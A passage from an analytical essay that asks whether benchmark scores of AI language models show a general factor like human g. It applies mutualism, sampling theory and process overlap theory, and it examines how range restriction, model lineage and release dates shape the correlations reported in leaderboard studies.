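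In their model, each ability grows toward a limit of its own, and support from other abilities carries it beyond that limit. Growth stops when the ability equals its own limit plus the support it receives. For two abilities x₁ and x₂ with limits K₁ and K₂ and support of strength m, this means:

x₁ = K₁ + mx₂

x₂ = K₂ + mx₁

The limits vary independently from person to person, while m is the same for everyone and must be below 1, or the abilities would grow forever. Solving the equations gives:

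x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²)

x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁)/(1 − m²)

Each ability now depends on both limits. If the limits have equal variances, the covariance of the two abilities is proportional to 2m and the variance of each is proportional to 1 + m². The correlation is therefore 2m/(1 + m²). When m = 0.5, it is 1/1.25, or 0.8, the same as in the table of eight models. The correlation is 0.73 when m is about 0.43.

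Adding the two equations gives the sum of the abilities, (K₁ + K₂)/(1 − m), and subtracting them gives the difference, (K₁ − K₂)/(1 + m). With m = 0.5, mutual support doubles the differences between people in their overall level and shrinks the gap between each person's two abilities by a third. The abilities are correlated because people then range mainly from low on both to high on both.

With more abilities, much weaker support between them is enough to produce a positive manifold. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities. Without support, the correlations were close to zero. When each ability supported every other with a strength of only 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well. They also divided the abilities into four groups, with support of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. This produced four group factors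 with a general factor above them, much as in real human test batteries. The correlations remained mostly positive even when about a fifth of the links between abilities were harmful.

In this model, two people can reach the same overall level for different reasons. One may have started with an unusually high limit for memory and the other with a high limit for language. Loadings are also hard to interpret, because an ability can have a high loading either because it supports many others or because many others support it. Improving the ability would be likely to help the others much only in the first case.

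If abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated by helping each other develop, as mutualism holds, the general factor should strengthen as children grow. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested this on 5,200 people aged from two and a half to 90, measuring the factor's strength with omega hierarchical. The factor strengthened slightly until about age ten, but much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests given at each age. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, while noting important limitations. Children have already developed a good deal by two and a half, so the test could have missed an earlier rise.

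Studies that follow the same people over time give mutualism more support. In one study, people with higher vocabulary scores later gained more in matrix reasoning, a kind of abstract puzzle, and people with higher reasoning scores gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model described these changes better than a model based on *g*. On balance, the human evidence suggests that ability in one area helps people improve in others, but it does not show that this accounts for most of the positive manifold.

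### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway (2016) proposed process overlap theory, the best-known modern descendant of Thomson's model, to explain the positive manifold without general intelligence. It replaces Thomson's undifferentiated elements with two kinds of mental process. As Burgoyne (2022) summarizes it, all cognitive tests draw on one pool of domain-general processes, which are needed for verbal, numerical and spatial problems. Tests of the same ability also draw on the same domain-specific processes. The general processes mainly involve attention and working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time.

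A version of the dice example shows how this produces group factors. Suppose each test uses 40 equally important processes. Two verbal tests share 16 general processes and 8 verbal ones, so they correlate at 24/40, or 0.6. A verbal test and a numerical test share only the 16 general processes, so they correlate at 0.4. If numerical tests overlap as much as verbal tests do, one tetrad difference is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.2. The theory therefore predicts the kind of misfit that real batteries show, while Thomson's single random pool does not.

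The example simplifies the theory, in which processes do not just add up. A weak general process can act as a bottleneck. Someone who knows geometry very well may still fail a spatial problem if they lose track of the steps.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities. They treat the general factor as formative, meaning that the scores make up the factor, whereas in a reflective model the factor causes the scores. The choice between these models may depend on the level of description. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, a reply to the theory, suggests that the positive manifold may be formative in biology but is probably reflective in psychology. Many separate features of the brain might combine into a single influence on thinking. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, argue that human scores contain two general factors,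 one formative and one reflective.

Process overlap theory is also closer to Spearman's than its conclusion suggests. If working memory were the only general process that varied much between people, the theory would reduce to one common cause. It conflicts with *g* only if several general processes vary at least partly independently.

### Is *g* a statistical myth?

Shalizi combines these arguments in an essay attacking the evidence for *g*. He argues that the case for *g* rests on factor analysis, which always finds a general factor when all the correlations are positive, and that many arrangements of causes can make them positive. To illustrate, he simulated a variant of Thomson's model with eleven tests, the number in a widely used adult IQ test. Each test depended on a random number of abilities from a shared pool of 500, plus a random number that no other test used. The simulation had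 2,766 abilities in total, all independent of one another, and only three of them contributed to all eleven tests.

Shalizi gave the tests to 1,000 simulated people. In the first run, one factor explained 48% of the variance, the loadings ranged from 0.42 to 0.96, and the data passed a standard test for the presence of a single factor (p = 0.709). Over a thousand repetitions, one factor explained 29% of the variance on average.

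The loadings also suggest that the factor was a fairly good estimate of each simulated person's overall strength across the shared pool. His first test used 478 of the 500 shared abilities and 28 of its own. By the dice formula, it should correlate with the total of the shared pool at 478/√(506 × 500), or 0.95, and its loading was 0.955. His fifth test used 229 shared abilities and 473 of its own, which gives 0.39, and its loading was 0.42. Shalizi calls the result an artifact, which is fair if one takes the factor for a single cause rather than a measure of overall strength.

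He does not claim to have shown that *g* is unreal. He compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which may show the right time but is no evidence of it. He also concedes that his simulated tests fit a single factor too well, since real intelligence tests fail the check that his passed. One way to correct this would be to divide the pool into specialized parts, as Thomson and process overlap theory do.

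Another of Shalizi's claims is about how psychologists make tests. He argues that intelligence tests correlate because their makers design them to, and that a new test will not gain acceptance unless it correlates with the old ones. The blogger Dalliard, in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, replies with a list of batteries whose makers had no interest in *g* or actively rejected it:

- Richard Woodcock regarded *g* as a statistical artifact and designed the 1989 revision of the Woodcock-Johnson battery to measure nine broad abilities. All 29 subtests correlated positively, at between 0.05 and 0.73. When the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed the scores, *g* accounted for 59% of the variance that the factors explained, more than the nine narrower factors together.
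- The CAS battery comes from a theory that replaces *g* with four separate processes. A joint analysis with a later Woodcock-Johnson edition found that the two batteries had statistically indistinguishable general factors.
- Jean Piaget devised his tasks to study stages that all children go through, and was not interested in differences between them. In a sample of 150 children, 27 of these tasks had loadings of 0.32 to 0.80 on a general factor. The sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which probably raised the loadings.
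- Participants in a Minnesota study of twins reared apart, along with many of their relatives, took 42 tests from three different batteries. All 861 correlations were positive.

The strongest evidence against a positive manifold came from J. P. Guilford, who believed there were as many as 160 separate abilities. He reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations between his tests were indistinguishable from zero. But his subjects were mostly university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population. When a later reanalysis corrected for this, all the correlations were positive.

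Dalliard has the better argument on this point. Test makers who tried to avoid the positive manifold kept finding it, so their preferences cannot be the main explanation for it in people. The manifold therefore needs another explanation, but it does not favor a single cause over the alternatives, because they all predict it too.

Dalliard also argues that sampling theory has trouble explaining why different batteries give the same general factor. If the factor reflects only the abilities that a particular battery uses, another battery should give another factor. Shalizi himself says that factors from different batteries will not agree except by luck. But both seem to be wrong, because if two large batteries draw at random from the same pool of abilities, both factors estimate the total of that pool and should agree closely.

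High correlations between tests guarantee much of this agreement, whatever causes the correlations. If every test correlates with every other at r, the totals of two separate batteries of k tests correlate at kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For batteries of ten benchmarks and Ilić's average correlation of 0.84, the formula gives 0.98, close to the 0.99 he found. The agreement between batteries therefore adds very little to the correlations he had already reported.

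Some of the objections to sampling that Dalliard takes from the psychologist Arthur Jensen are stronger. Vocabulary tests and abstract puzzles seem to share few elements, yet they correlate more highly than repeating digits forward and repeating them backward, which seem to share many. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and leave another intact, even if the two correlate highly in the population. If they correlated because they used the same elements, damage to one should usually harm the other. Jensen compares such abilities to two motors that run off one battery. Both slow down as the battery drains, but breaking one motor has no effect on the other.

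The brain-damage evidence is a problem for sampling theory but not for mutualism. As van der Maas and colleagues point out, abilities that helped each other develop may no longer depend on each other in an adult. The first two objections rely on guesses about which tests have elements in common, and no one can check those guesses by counting Thomson's bonds. This also counts against sampling theory, because a defender can explain any high correlation by supposing more overlap. Jensen considered the theory too vague to be directly falsified.

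Dalliard's last argument is that *g* would still be real even if the sampling theory were correct. A person's height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, but it is still a real dimension on which people differ. He says the same would be true of *g* if mutualism were correct. This is a good defense of *g* as a summary, and it agrees with Shalizi's own loadings. But making it means giving up the claim that a single cause produces the correlations. Someone who accepts the comparison with height should not expect to find one part of the brain, or of an AI model, that accounts for the general factor.

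### Which observations could decide

Correlations alone cannot show whether a positive manifold has one cause. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived Thomson's model in 2009 and found it as viable as Spearman's, both statistically and biologically. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary showed how to fit Thomson's model to data and concluded that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, even though they have radically different implications for how the brain works. The simplest kind of mutualism, in which all the links are equally strong, is also statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings.

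Tetrad differences don't help to choose between these accounts, because each can be adjusted to fit tetrads that are not zero. A defender of *g* can add group factors, a defender of sampling can divide the pool, and a defender of mutualism can make some links stronger than others. Adding more models or benchmarks to the score matrix would make the correlations more precise but would not rule out these adjustments.

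In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a research note first written in 2010, Shalizi suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead. If a few common factors determine the expected scores on many tests, those scores must lie on a flat surface with only a few dimensions. Thomson's model has more abilities than tests, so it imposes no such limit. The idea is attractive for AI models because researchers can reduce noise by running the same benchmark many times. But it works only if all other variation is noise. Spearman's theory also gives each test a stable factor of its own, and these specific factors would fill the remaining dimensions.

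Correlations also cannot rule out an upstream cause. Shalizi imagines three abilities that depend on different genes and parts of the brain, where training one does not improve the others. They could still correlate because nutrition, illness and schooling affect all three. The highest factor would then measure the quality of a child's environment.

A weak upstream cause can produce a strong correlation between test scores. Suppose two test scores are each the sum of 100 elements with variance 1. The tests share no elements, but an outside influence gives every pair of elements a correlation of 0.03. The covariance of the two scores is 100 × 100 × 0.03, or 300, and the variance of each score is 100 + 100 × 99 × 0.03, or 397. The correlation between the tests is therefore 300/397, or 0.76. The influence has little effect on any one element, but its effects add up over 100 of them. Training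 compute is an obvious candidate for such an influence on AI models.

These theories are about people, so applying them to networks requires interpretation. On the single-cause account, a network would use one mechanism for all the benchmarks, and that mechanism would work better in some models than in others. Tredoux briefly makes a similar connection, saying that machine intelligence can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or other inputs, to turn problems that look different into the same problem. A network that did this for most tasks could have something resembling Spearman's *g*. Experiments that alter a model and test it again would provide more informative evidence.

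On the sampling account, a network would have many components that it reuses in different combinations, and models would differ in how well they had learned each one. Process overlap theory would add that some components serve all kinds of tasks while others serve only one kind, such as coding. On the mutualism account, learning to code in training would make mathematics easier to learn, and vice versa, even if the finished network used different parts for each.

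If these interpretations are right, the accounts make different predictions about experiments on a single model:

| Account | Damage to one component of the finished model | Further training on one skill |
|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | Damage to the shared mechanism lowers all scores, most on the benchmarks with high loadings | Other skills improve if the training strengthens the shared mechanism |
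| Many reused components | Each component affects a different set of benchmarks | Skills that use the same components improve |
| Mutual support | Only the skills that use the component get worse | Other skills become easier to learn |
| Upstream cause only | Only the skills that use the component get worse | Other skills stay the same |

A drop in all the scores could come from damage to one shared mechanism or to many reused components. If each benchmark uses a random 73% of the components, disabling a random tenth of all the components removes about a tenth of what each benchmark uses, so all the scores fall. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to disable components one at a time. The pattern of losses should change from one component to the next if the benchmarks reuse many components. If they share one mechanism, disabling any part of it should produce much the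 same pattern, and disabling other components should affect only a few benchmarks.

Mutualism and an upstream cause predict the same effects from damage, so telling them apart requires experiments on training. A researcher could train several copies of a small model on different amounts of code but the same mathematics data, then compare how quickly they learn mathematics. Mutualism also predicts that correlations between skills start low and rise during training. Testing this would require many separately trained models, each scored at several stages of training.

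## How much depends on which models are sampled?

The table of eight invented models has a strong general factor, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of benchmarks. Removing the four weaker models reduces the correlations among knowledge, mathematics and coding to exactly zero, even though no score changes. These correlations are also zero among the four weaker models alone. A correlation describes how the models in a population differ from one another, so it can change whenever models join or leave that population.

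### Two tiers of models

Any population that mixes a strong group with a weak one can behave like this. Suppose a score matrix contains two equally large tiers of models. Within each tier, scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated, and each benchmark has a standard deviation of 1. The upper tier averages 3 points higher on both benchmarks.

1. Each tier's average is 1.5 points from the overall average, which adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the variance of each benchmark. The total variance is 3.25.
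2. The upper tier is ahead on both benchmarks, so the covariance between them is also 2.25.
3. The correlation is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69.

That is close to the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found among real models. The correlation also depends on the mix of tiers, and it drops to 0.45 if the upper tier makes up only a tenth of the rows.

The figure of 0.69 correctly describes the pooled models, and something must have put the upper tier ahead on both benchmarks. But it doesn't help someone choose between two models in the same tier, where a high score on one benchmark doesn't predict the score on the other.

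However, the zero correlations within tiers are only weak evidence against an internal capacity. If all the models in the upper tier have about the same reasoning ability, that ability cannot explain why one scores higher than another, even if they all rely on it for every question.

### Keeping only the leaders

Statisticians call the loss of correlation in a narrower sample range restriction. Take two benchmarks that correlate at 0.8 across a large population with normally distributed scores, and keep only the models in the top 10% on the first benchmark. The standard deviation on that benchmark falls to 0.41 of its original value. If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one, the correlation among the remaining models is

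ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

which comes to 0.48.

The drop is larger if the analyst picks the leaders by their average on the two benchmarks, as a leaderboard does. The correlation is then 0.21 among the top 10% and about −0.07 among the top 1%. A model that is relatively weak on one benchmark can reach the top 1% only by being unusually strong on the other, which cancels the positive correlation.

Real benchmarks show range restriction too. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found that two benchmarks can agree strongly across a wide range of models but only weakly among the top few. Small samples make agreement among the top models even harder to measure. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 for 15 models when the true correlation is near zero. So a study of 15 top models could easily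 find a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3 between two unrelated benchmarks.

Psychologists can often correct for range restriction, as in the reanalysis of Guilford's university students, because they have a reference population, such as all the adults in a country. AI models have no such population. A leaderboard contains whatever its users submitted, and nobody can say what proportion of the models should be small, old or badly trained. Epoch AI's correlations even use different models from one pair of benchmarks to the next. Estimates of the general factor's strength, such as 65.6% or 90%, therefore don't apply to AI models in general and need to be reported with a description of the models sampled.

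### Many entries from a few base models

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) traced the ancestry of 2,934 models on the newer version of the Hugging Face leaderboard. About 60% were fine-tuned or merged versions of other models, and more than 140 descended from a single base model, Qwen 2.5-7B. The true share of derived models is probably higher, because the researchers relied on tags that uploaders add to a model's page, and models with missing tags fall into the other 40%.

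Closely related models perform similarly. Tamura and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly by averaging its close relatives' results on that question. Across the whole leaderboard, these predictions correlated at 0.52 with actual performance, compared with only 0.26 for predictions from a neural network that used each model's architecture, parameter count and type.

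Treating related models as independent makes a correlation look more precise than it is. If a leaderboard had 40 base models and 99 exact copies of each, the correlation between two benchmarks would be the same as for the 40 models alone. But for a correlation near zero, a standard error calculated from 4,000 supposedly independent models would be about 0.016, when the correct figure is 0.16.

Unequal family sizes can also change the correlation. In the table of eight models, knowledge and mathematics correlate at 0.8. Adding nine copies of Model A, which scores 80 on both, raises this to 0.90. Adding nine copies of Model B instead, which scores 80 on knowledge and 60 on mathematics, lowers it to 0.76. The table has only eight distinct models in both cases. Because each member is counted separately, a large family can strengthen or weaken the general factor, depending on how its members score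 on each benchmark.

Ilić and Gignac still found an average correlation of 0.73 after discarding 85% of the leaderboard, so near-copies are not the main reason for the high correlations among real models. Near-copies are a more serious worry for studies that report tiny margins of error based on thousands of entries.

### Ways to correct for lineage

Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates by name, which addresses both precision and weighting. This method fails when a developer gives a fine-tuned model a new name that doesn't mention the model it was built from.

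Analysts can instead keep every entry and add a random effect for each family. They then estimate an offset for each family on each benchmark and separate it from the differences between models in the same family. Whether to remove these offsets depends on the question. If the two tiers in the earlier example were two families, removing the offsets would reduce the correlation from 0.69 to zero. Zero is the right answer for models with a common ancestor, but removing the offsets also discards the evidence about whether better base models are better at everything. A good analysis would report the correlations between families and within them separately.

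Both methods require knowing which models are related. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) inferred this from the models' outputs, using a technique that geneticists use to compare populations. They cut off passages of mathematics or code after 20 to 100 characters and had each model continue them, treating each passage as a gene and each continuation as a variant of it. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide words into tokens differently. With 128 passages and 32 continuations of each, the test takes 4,096 short queries per model.

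To score the similarity of two models, the method multiplies their probabilities for each continuation and adds up the products. It then divides this total by the square root of the product of the two models' sums of squared probabilities. Suppose one model continues a passage with "then" half the time and "thus" half the time, and another always writes "then". Their similarity is 0.5/√(0.5 × 1), or 0.71. A score of 1 means identical probabilities, and 0 means that the models never give the same continuation. An algorithm then converts the similarities into a family tree.

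Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. For five models in the Mistral family with documented histories, the tree built from mathematics passages matched the true one. The tree from code passages had the right branches but the wrong root. Most of the larger families also formed clear clusters.

The method cannot always distinguish shared ancestry from shared training data. The tree mixed Falcon, OPT, Pythia and some GPT-3 models together, probably because several were trained on versions of the same web archive. Chat models are also hard to compare because their interfaces add text to the prompt, so two models may not be continuing the same passage. Finally, the tree-building algorithm assumes that ancestors are absent from the sample. But a base model such as Mistral 7B is usually sampled along with its descendants, so the algorithm places it at the tip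 of a branch when it belongs at a fork.

Models with similar outputs also tend to have similar benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues trained a predictor of scores on the similarities between models' outputs, leaving out one model family at a time. Its predictions for the missing families correlated with their actual scores at 0.68 on average. This complicates studies of the general factor, because an analyst who removes models with similar outputs may also remove unrelated models that are about equally good.

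*LLM DNA* (2025) describes a newer tree, built from the behavior of 305 models, which also groups the main families correctly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses 114 models, chosen without a tree so that no two have patterns of right and wrong answers that correlate at 0.8 or more. This rule excludes copies even if they have been renamed. But it can also exclude unrelated models of similar ability, because they will pass the same easy questions and fail the same hard ones. Strong models are probably the most likely to be excluded this way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are accurate models, come from the same developer or have the same base architecture.

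None of these filters gives a sample of independent models, so the uncertainty calculation has to allow for the remaining dependence. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, faced a related problem. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in 37 of them. They resampled whole models and kept each model's pairs together. For the general factor, the equivalent would be to resample whole model families, recalculate the factor each time and report how much it varies.

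### Six structures for 4,287 models

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to deal with these problems. It uses nearly 88 million individual answers from 4,287 submissions to the newer Hugging Face leaderboard, up to March 2025. The answers cover the same six benchmarks that Federiakin analyzed: BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science), IFEval (following formatting instructions), competition mathematics, MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and MuSR (reasoning over long stories).

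The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many to analyze at once, so the researchers drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted six possible structures to the answers, and repeated this 400 times with new questions. The table gives two of their measures. Comparative fit is 0 for a structure that does no better than treating all the questions as unrelated and 1 for a perfect fit, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. Prediction is measured on answers held back from the fitting. It is the chance that the fitted structure gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

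| Structure | Assumption | Comparative fit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One unrelated ability per benchmark | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| General factor only | One ability for everything | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor acts through six benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities, correlated in any pattern | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general factor and six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.84 | 0.95 |
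| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark factors may correlate | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model, which fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all the repetitions. The correlated bifactor model fitted better still but predicted new answers much worse, which suggests that it overfitted the sample.

A structure with six unrelated abilities predicted answers as well as one with a general factor, so predictive accuracy doesn't favor a general factor. A model's separate score on each benchmark already includes whatever is general, so a structure can predict answers without representing the correlations between benchmarks. The evidence for a general factor is that the structure with unrelated abilities fit the data very badly.

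The similar fit of the hierarchical and correlated structures is more informative. The correlated structure freely estimates all 15 correlations among the six benchmark factors, while the hierarchical structure has to reproduce them from six loadings on one general factor. It could have fitted badly, as a one-factor model does when tetrad differences are far from zero. It fitted almost as well, at 0.803 against 0.804, although the correlated structure did better in 91% of the repetitions under a stricter comparison. One dimension therefore summarizes well how these six benchmarks relate to each other across these models. This doesn't show that the models have a single underlying capacity, because Thomson's dice, which had no general factor, would have passed the same test.

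None of the structures reached 0.95, and all tended to underestimate the relations between questions from different benchmarks. The answers therefore contain shared patterns that neither the general factor nor the benchmark factors capture. Shared formatting habits or similar responses to multiple-choice options could produce these patterns.

The researchers also checked whether the benchmark factors reflect the benchmarks. In each repetition, they randomly reassigned the questions to benchmarks, keeping the same number in each, and fitted the structures again. The bifactor model's fit fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80, still above the 0.76 of a general factor alone. Nearly half of the improvement from adding benchmark factors therefore remained when those factors grouped questions arbitrarily. This is a good reason to distrust the benchmark factors, but it doesn't test the general factor,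 which loads on every question whatever its label.

### Who submitted the model

In a separate analysis, Hardy and colleagues divided the variance in benchmark scores among its possible sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, the contributor for 8.6%, the architecture for 4.2%, and the type of tuning and deployment for 1.9%. Most of the rest came from combinations of these. A hard benchmark is hard for every model, so difficulty doesn't affect how the models rank. If it is excluded, the contributor accounts for about 15% of the remaining variance.

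The researchers say that their contributor effects account for the dependence among related entries, but the effects capture only part of it. A contributor here is a Hugging Face account, subdivided by whether the submitted model or its base model is still available. A hundred people who fine-tune the same Qwen model count as a hundred contributors, and one person who fine-tunes both Qwen and Llama models can count as one. The analysis measures the influence of individual developers' methods and resources better than it measures the influence of a shared base model. Contributors accounted for only 3.0% of the variation in scores on the general and benchmark factors after controls for size and tuning, but a base-model effect could be much larger.

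### Only one model stays in the top 1%

Hardy and colleagues compared the official leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score, with a ranking on the general factor. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model in the top 1% of the leaderboard was also in the top 1% on the general factor. At the bottom, 64% kept their place.

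Some reshuffling is inevitable, because range restriction applies to rankings too and small changes in score can reorder models that are close together. But these effects do not seem large enough to explain all of the reshuffling. If the scores behind both rankings were normally distributed and correlated at this level, about half of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% should have stayed there.

One likely reason is that leading entries gained points on particular benchmarks. The leaderboard gives IFEval and competition mathematics the same weight as each of the other four benchmarks, whereas a bifactor model attributes gains on just one benchmark to that benchmark's own factor. The estimation method may also contribute. The researchers used each model's size and tuning to help calculate its position, which pulls the estimate toward the level typical of similar models. A small model with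 excellent answers could therefore rank lower because it is small. Averaging over many draws of questions would not remove this effect, because it is present in every draw. The result is a strong reason not to treat a leaderboard average as a measure of the general factor, but the new order at the top is also somewhat doubtful.

### Does model size work through one pathway?

Size is the best-documented upstream cause on this leaderboard. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, ten times as many parameters goes with an increase of 1.05 on the general factor, roughly one standard deviation. Size had little further effect on most of the benchmark factors:

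| Factor | Change with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|
| General | 1.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.13 |
| GPQA | 0.07 |
| MuSR | 0.04 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 |

Extra parameters could produce this table by building one general capacity that raises all the scores, or by improving six unrelated skills, one for each benchmark, by similar amounts. A bifactor model assigns whatever the benchmarks have in common to the general factor, so that factor becomes a proxy for size. Its slope against size is steep, and the slopes of the benchmark factors are zero.

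The table rules out the possibility that size mainly helped with mathematics, because most of its effect would then have appeared in the mathematics factor. The slope of 0.52 for MMLU-Pro also counts against the idea that size affects scores only through the general factor. Larger networks can store more facts, which seems to help on a knowledge test beyond any general improvement. The near-zero slopes for GPQA, MuSR and BIG-Bench Hard are weaker evidence, because scores on those benchmark factors have reliabilities below 0.3 once the general factor is removed.

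Tuning had a very different effect from size. Models submitted with a chat template, which usually indicates instruction tuning, scored 1.82 higher on the IFEval factor, 0.22 lower on the general factor and 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor. An upstream cause can therefore raise one benchmark a lot without raising the rest, so the effect of size across many benchmarks is a finding about size and does not follow automatically from how the factors are defined.

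Size is also far from the only cause of the correlations. Its correlation with the general factor was 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's data. Suppose size affects the scores only through the factor, and every test has a loading of 0.85, which gives their average correlation of 0.73. Each test then correlates with size at 0.85 × 0.54, or 0.46, and the correlation between two tests among models of equal size is

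(0.73 − 0.46²)/(1 − 0.46²) = 0.66

Holding model size constant would barely weaken the positive correlations among benchmark scores. This calculation assumes a straight-line relation between size and scores, but the real relation flattens for larger models, so size may explain somewhat more. Even so, most of the correlation must come from something else. Possible causes include training data, developers' skill, release date, and an internal capacity that varies among models of the same size.

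### Stable across questions

Hardy and colleagues conclude that "a strong general factor is real and stable across item perturbations". Their evidence for stability is good. The slope of the general factor on model size has a reliability of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies that the slope typically varied by only about 0.2 from one draw of questions to the next. They contrast this with a reliability of 0.53 for the effect of size on ordinary benchmark scores. The two figures measure different things, which Hardy and colleagues partly acknowledge in a footnote. The 0.53 reflects how much the effect varies across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of tuning, while the 0.97 comes from redrawing the questions for the same models.

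Redrawing the questions tests only whether a result depends on which questions are used, so this kind of stability does not show that the factor is real in any causal sense. If someone drew new questions 400 times for the two tiers of models in the earlier example, the upper tier would be ahead on both benchmarks every time, and the correlation would stay near 0.69, even though the benchmarks are unrelated within each tier.

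Elsewhere the paper is more careful. It warns against interpreting the estimates causally, describes the leaderboard as unrepresentative of language models in general, and notes that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data. The claim is justified if "real" means that the factor is reproducible on this leaderboard.

A more demanding test could use only the leaderboard's descendants of Qwen 2.5-7B, which have the same number of parameters and the same original training. If scores on different benchmarks still correlate strongly and positively across these models, differences in size or original training can't be the reason. A lack of correlation would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that differences in size and original training produce the general factor across the whole leaderboard, or that these models all inherited about the same amount of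 a capacity they use on every benchmark.

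## Does the factor hold as models change over time?

The model population keeps changing because developers release new models every few months and stop testing old ones. If the general factor only reflects later models beating earlier ones at everything, it should nearly vanish among models released at the same time. In the most detailed study of this question, Krakauer concluded that the factor strengthened until early 2024 and has weakened since. There is fairly good evidence that the factor persists among models released at the same time, but much weaker evidence that it has declined.

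Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, starting with GPT-2. Of the 546 possible scores, 246 are available, or 45% (Krakauer reports 42%). Early models have no scores on benchmarks that did not yet exist, and developers seldom run old benchmarks on new models. Most of the analysis therefore uses five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA). Nineteen models have scores on all five, and 22 have scores on the four other than GPQA Diamond. The first component explains 90% of the variance on the five benchmarks and 93% on the four.

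### Removing the time trend

To find out how much of this comes from general progress, Krakauer detrended the scores:

1. For each benchmark, fit a straight line to the scores by release date.
2. Subtract the line's value at each model's release date from that model's score. The remainder shows how far the model was ahead of its time on that benchmark, or behind it.
3. Correlate the remainders across benchmarks and recompute the first component.

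The trend lines rise by 9 points a year on MMLU and by 34 on MATH, and release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. With these trends removed, all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks are still positive, with an average of 0.71. The original average must have been about 0.87, because a first component that explains 90% of the variance in five benchmarks, with nearly equal weights, implies a mean correlation of (4.5 − 1)/4. Removing the trends reduces the variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks and from 93% to 81% on four.

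Models that did better in mathematics than expected for their release date also tended to do better in coding, so the general factor reflects more than general improvement over time. This is the study's best-supported result.

The remaining 77% doesn't necessarily come from inside the models. The matrix includes three versions of Claude 3 that Anthropic released together, from the cheap Haiku to the expensive Opus. Because they share a release date, detrending doesn't remove the differences between them. If Opus is ahead on every benchmark because Anthropic used more computing power on it, the detrended correlations still include the effect of that computing power.

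A straight line may also be the wrong shape for the trend over time. When Epoch AI examined whether progress had accelerated, separate lines for reasoning models (which write out long chains of steps before answering) and other models fitted best on three of its four measures. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single line through both groups leaves many reasoning models above it on several benchmarks at once, which creates a positive correlation between benchmarks that still comes from change over time.

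### Comparing one period with another

Krakauer also split the timeline into four periods, according to how developers were mainly improving their models, and analysed each period separately.

| Period | Models with four scores | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | Not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 92% (7 models) |
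| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Not calculated |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to developers taking different technical paths, and argues that release dates cannot explain it because there is almost no time trend within six months. That is reasonable for the later period, which lasted six months, but the earlier one lasted thirteen. If releases are spread evenly within each period, the variance in release dates is (13/6)², or about 4.7, times as large in the earlier period, so the time trend contributes more to the 92% than to the 77%.

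Krakauer also notes that the later period's 77% matches the detrended figure for all 19 models, and takes this to confirm that both measure the factor without the trend. But if the method worked as described, I would expect the two figures to differ, because the 19 models include the seven from the earlier period, whose figure was 92%.

The samples are also tiny. With seven models, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.99, and a correlation of 0.71 has one from −0.09 to 0.95. Averaging ten correlations reduces this uncertainty less than it would if they were independent, because all ten come from the same seven models. The paper's permutation tests show that the first component is stronger than chance in each period, but they don't test whether its strength differs between the periods.

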